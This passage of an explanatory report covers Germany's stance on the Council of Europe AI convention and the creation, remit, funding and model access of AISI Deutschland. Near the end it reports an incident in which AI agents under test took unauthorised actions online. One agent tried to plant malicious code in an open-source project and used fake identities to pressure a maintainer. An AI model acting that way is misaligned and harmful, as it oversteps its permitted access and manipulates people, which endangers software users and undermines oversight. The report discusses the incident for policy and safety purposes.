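Germany could thus still become a party, but it has shown no sign of wanting to. It attached no statement to either vote. In its report on the Council of Europe's work in 2024, which reached parliament in June 2026, the federal government wrote that the EU represents its member states because it is "ausschließlich zuständig" (exclusively responsible) for the treaty (Bundesregierung, 2026). This matches the Commission's position and includes none of the reservations expressed by Italy or Portugal.

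The European Parliament consented in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Once the Conference meets, Germany may send one representative as part of the EU's delegation. Germany will also help pay for the meetings, because the Council of Europe's members fund them through its ordinary budget. It supplied about 13 percent of the members' compulsory contributions in 2024.

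### Three AI systems in Germany

How far the Framework Convention will reach in Germany depends on who uses an AI system and for what purpose.

If a private company in Stuttgart uses software to rank job applicants, and is not acting for a public authority, the treaty covers it only through Article 3(1)(b) and the EU's declaration, which leads to the AI Act. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires, among other things, suitable data, human oversight and notice to the applicants. A rejected applicant would rely on the AI Act, data protection law or Germany's equal treatment law, and the treaty would be of little help. If the company were selecting staff on behalf of a city government, Article 3(1)(a) would apply instead, and the EU would have been obliged to cover it.

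Suppose a state police force uses facial recognition to identify a burglar from camera footage. The police are a public authority, so Article 3(1)(a) covers them. The treaty again takes effect through the AI Act, which bans some police uses of AI and treats many others, including this one, as high-risk. The Act also binds the federal states, which run most German police forces. A counterterrorism case would be less clear, because the treaty exempts activities "related to" protecting national security, whereas the AI Act exempts only systems used exclusively for that purpose. The Act would still cover a system that the police use for both burglary and terrorism investigations, even if the treaty did not cover part of that work.

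Finally, the Federal Intelligence Service, Germany's foreign intelligence agency, might use AI to sort intercepted messages for signs of an attack. Parties do not have to apply the treaty to this use, and the AI Act does not apply either if the system serves only national security. Both exemptions hold even if a private contractor runs the software. The agency must still obey the Basic Law and the European Convention on Human Rights, which Germany has ratified itself. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the Basic Law's protection against state surveillance also covers foreigners abroad.

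## Why did Germany have no AI safety institute until 2026, and what has it set up?

Germany promised in May 2024 to support AI safety institutes, but took two years to decide to set up its own. The government has never clearly explained the delay. The most likely reason is that the government saw advanced AI as a matter for EU regulation and research funding, and only began to treat it as a question of national security when Anthropic's Mythos model caused concern about cyberattacks in 2026. AISI Deutschland started work on 31 August 2026. For now it relies on two existing authorities, the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, and the government has not published a budget for it.

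### What Germany promised in Seoul

Germany signed a declaration at the 2024 summit whose annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, concerns public institutes that help with safety research, test AI systems or develop guidance on them. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) write that Germany committed to supporting the development of such institutes and networks between them.

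A government can support AI safety institutes without founding one. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, read the Seoul summit texts as a recommendation that states set up their own. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, describes a looser promise that also covers comparable bodies. Neither version includes a deadline. The looser reading is probably right, because Bitkom wanted a German institute and had no reason to play the promise down.

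### The government's reasons

The government came closest to an explanation in its July 2025 reply to the AfD, which had asked whether Germany would create a central body to test AI systems that can modify themselves. The government answered only that a future law would name the authorities enforcing the AI Act. Its reply also made two other points relevant to the lack of an institute.

One argument against a German institute was that the EU AI Office already supervises general-purpose AI models and reports to member states on unforeseen risks. This is a good reason not to create a second regulator, but a weaker reason not to have an institute, because the AI Office has no mandate for national security, as Fox and Leicht pointed out. France, which is also subject to the EU AI Act, announced its own institute in February 2025.

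The German government also wrote that research programmes and regulators, as well as safety institutes, could contribute to the international network of safety institutes planned in Seoul. Germany had research to offer. The government had spent about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary projects on safe and ethical AI. It also gave €50 million a year to five university AI centres, which do some work of this kind.

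But Germany does not seem to have used this route into the network. According to Fox and Leicht, Germany and Italy were the only signatories of the Seoul text that were outside the network in March 2025. The government's reading may explain why it saw no urgent need to found an institute, but not why no other German body took part.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has an Institute for AI Safety and Security that is easy to confuse with AISI Deutschland. The institute formally opened in November 2022, according to DLR's *Research for reliable and secure artificial intelligence* (2022). It has sites in Ulm and Sankt Augustin, and its subjects include secure data exchange, self-driving vehicles, and AI that meets technical standards. It does applied technology research, and the government did not set it up to assess frontier AI.

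### Other possible reasons

The BSI, which the government later made half of AISI Deutschland's core, had been publishing on the security of AI systems for several years. That work may have made a new body seem unnecessary, but in June 2026 Bitkom wrote that the government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of what frontier AI models could do.

Ministers may also have feared duplicating existing work, since the OECD had already found German AI governance fragmented, but there is no good evidence that they delayed the decision for this reason. Kevin Baum, one of the researchers who later proposed an institute, warned against simply building "another centre", according to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, a post by CERTAIN, a research centre for trustworthy AI. He used the point to argue for an institute that would connect existing bodies.

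The change of government explains part of the delay. Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024 and Merz took office in May 2025, so for about six months Germany had no government able to start a large project. The new Digital Ministry then needed time to organise itself. But the old coalition had almost six months to act after the Seoul summit, and Merz's government took another thirteen months to do so.

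None of these reasons would have stopped a government that considered an institute urgent. Fox and Leicht complained in 2025 that German politicians talked about AI as a key technology but did not take its importance for national security seriously. Their explanation fits the record best, although both were campaigning for an institute.

### The campaign and the Mythos model

Fox and Leicht worked for Kira, a think tank on AI risks. On 17 March 2025, during coalition negotiations, Kira sent their paper to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries then responsible for digital affairs and the economy, according to *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kira's entry in parliament's lobby register.

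They proposed an institute with three tasks: spotting new AI developments early, advising the government on AI and national security, and researching AI-enabled threats. Their main argument was that without its own experts, Germany would depend on Britain or the United States to share important findings in time. Even if those countries did, the German government would need someone who could understand the findings and act on them.

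In October 2025 a group of researchers proposed a broader institute, which they called DAISI. The group included Baum, Kristian Kersting and Patrick Schramowski from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), and colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the CISPA cybersecurity centre. According to CERTAIN, their guiding idea was to enable the use of AI rather than slow it down.

Anthropic's Mythos model made the question of a German institute urgent in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's new abilities in cyberattack and defence, and CERTAIN reports that it was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release. If so, the German government had no early access and depended on others to tell it what the model could do.

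Wählisch (2026) recounts in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that people in Germany worried attackers could use Mythos against the financial system. KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, called for an institute in its lobby register entry *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026) so that Germany would be prepared for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The industry group Bitkom cited Mythos in its own proposal.

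Mythos was probably the deciding factor. In June 2026 the AI Office and the BSI were still active, and a new institute still risked duplicating their work. But a foreign company now had a model with obvious consequences for German security, and another European government knew more about it than Germany's did. The earlier proposals probably helped too, because ministers did not have to start from nothing.

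### What AISI Deutschland does

On 8 June 2026, the National Security Council, chaired by the chancellor, decided to create the institute. It was meant to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany and to work with similar institutes abroad, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Wildberger said it would follow the British model, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

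A small core team was already at work in early August. The institute officially launched in Berlin on 31 August without a photo opportunity or much ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

In this first phase the institute is "virtual", meaning it draws on staff and equipment at two existing authorities. According to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the BSI handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly. For example, the BSI would examine whether a model can break into a bank's network, while the Federal Network Agency would probably examine whether a model might ignore its operator's instructions, although the two authorities work together on loss of control. The Digital Ministry and the Interior Ministry share responsibility for the institute.

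AISI Deutschland tests capable models, studies their effects on security and advises the government. It is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. In announcing the launch, the Digital Ministry cited recent AI safety incidents and the growing risk of losing control of AI, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026).

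The government plans to expand the institute's capacity and the range of subjects it covers in a second phase. The institute would then also assess the opportunities of AI and share security findings with companies and civil society. Pralle and colleagues note that the government has not fully defined the limits of this wider role.

The institute's location after the first phase also seems to be open. Saarland and Bavaria had both campaigned to host it, and Saarland offered to pay the rent for a time. The government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly so that the institute would be close to the ministries it advises. Saarland intends to try again for the second phase.

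### Britain, France and the international network

The institute already exchanges technical information with its British and French counterparts and with the EU AI Office. These contacts are useful because the British institute has years of experience testing models, and the AI Act lets the AI Office require information from developers.

There is no public confirmation that AISI Deutschland has joined the international network. Pralle and colleagues conclude from German joint statements with Britain and France that it is intended to join, so for now it is safer to call Germany a prospective member. Germany does have an indirect link through the EU AI Office, which takes part in the network.

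Membership would make it easier to share testing methods and results, but it would not automatically give German researchers access to unreleased models, because the companies that own the models decide who gets it. Bitkom argues that Britain's institute got its access by building expertise that developers found useful.

### A narrow or a broad remit

Supporters of the institute disagree about what it should study. Bitkom wants it to deal only with the effects of frontier AI on national security and sovereignty, specifically cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Bitkom would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already handle them. Kira also wants a narrow security remit.

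According to Wählisch, the DFKI researchers would have a public institute cover privacy, ethics and human oversight, as well as the use of AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement. On this view, the institute should examine how AI affects society as a whole. Many people are more likely to encounter AI in a job application or a hospital than in a cyberattack, and an institute that ignored those uses would have little useful information for them.

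Bitkom mainly argues that the institute needs a narrow focus. With a few dozen specialists, it could easily spend its time on questions that other authorities can answer, and top researchers might not want to work there. A clear remit also matters to developers. Pralle and colleagues warn that companies may hold back if they cannot tell whether the institute will later move closer to regulation.

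The narrow remit is the better starting point, because Germany already has authorities for data protection and workplace safety but had no dedicated public body for testing frontier AI before 2026. There is still a case for a broader one, since the same fault in a model can be both a security risk and a danger to patients. The institute should be able to pass such a finding to the responsible authority without needing its own expertise in hospitals.

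Even a narrow remit leaves difficult choices about which models to cover. Pralle and colleagues suggest including specialised models that could cause comparable harm, such as models trained on genetic data that might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. These may not count as general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. But if the institute followed every specialised model, it could lose its focus on frontier AI.

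### Will developers share confidential models?

The British institute relies on companies to give it models before release, and AISI Deutschland will have to do the same. Its structure could make getting that access harder, because the Federal Network Agency enforces the AI Act in Germany and the BSI has enforcement powers in information security.

If a developer lets the institute test an unreleased model and the testers find a serious weakness, the developer might worry that the Federal Network Agency would use this information to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. According to Pralle and colleagues, the agency can legally make such a request when it needs help with its own supervisory work. A cautious developer might therefore prefer to share the model only with Britain.

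The government answers that the institute has no regulatory role, and the BSI has confirmed this. Some developers also seem willing to cooperate. OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), a lobby register entry from August, supports a German institute and offers the company's experience from abroad. This is encouraging, but the entry does not commit OpenAI to sharing unreleased models.

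Pralle and colleagues propose that the institute give the two authorities only general findings that do not identify a developer. This would protect confidential information but would be difficult to organise at present, because the institute is built from the same authorities that are not supposed to see it. A separate organisation could keep the two jobs apart more convincingly.

Too much separation would cause another problem. Wählisch asks who could demand action if the institute found a serious threat, and when it would have to involve the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the EU AI Office. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it. If the testers found that a model could disable a power grid and the developer refused to fix it, confidentiality would be a poor reason not to tell the BSI. The government could reduce both problems by agreeing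 with developers in advance which findings the institute must report, and to whom.

Developers and the public also need to know that the tests are safe. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the internet. One tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The institute, which had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it, disclosed the incident and set out to change its testing practices. Wählisch recommends that Germany adopt strict limits on access, constant monitoring and independent reviews of serious incidents from the start.

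### Money, staff and the plans for later

The British institute receives £66 million a year, or a little over €76 million at the exchange rate Bitkom used. Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the German institute's first two years and at least €75 million a year afterwards. In 2025, Kira suggested about €60 million a year.

Both proposals essentially asked for a German institute of British size. Kira based its figure on what it understood Britain was planning to spend, and Bitkom used the newer British budget. Bitkom proposed starting lower, at €50 million a year, and releasing the money only as the institute hired leading experts.

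Even with the same budget, a German institute would not necessarily match Britain's, which has more than 250 employees, priority access to public computing power, and more competitive salaries than the rest of the civil service. In Germany, a rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* generally stops federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees. AI safety specialists are expensive, and according to an industry report cited by Pralle and colleagues, their pay has risen by 45 percent since 2023.

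Kira and Bitkom therefore want the institute to become a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. Kira's model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A special law lets SPRIND pay more where there are compelling reasons and carry over part of its budget into the next year. The government could still give the company instructions. But a new company would not receive these freedoms automatically, so parliament would probably have to pass a similar law for AISI Deutschland. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could be given comparable flexibility.

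The government has not chosen any of these options. In October 2026 it told parliament that it had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or finances and would build it up step by step (Drucksache 21/8727, summarised in Deutscher Bundestag, *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI*, 27 October 2026). A more detailed plan does not appear to have followed by early December.
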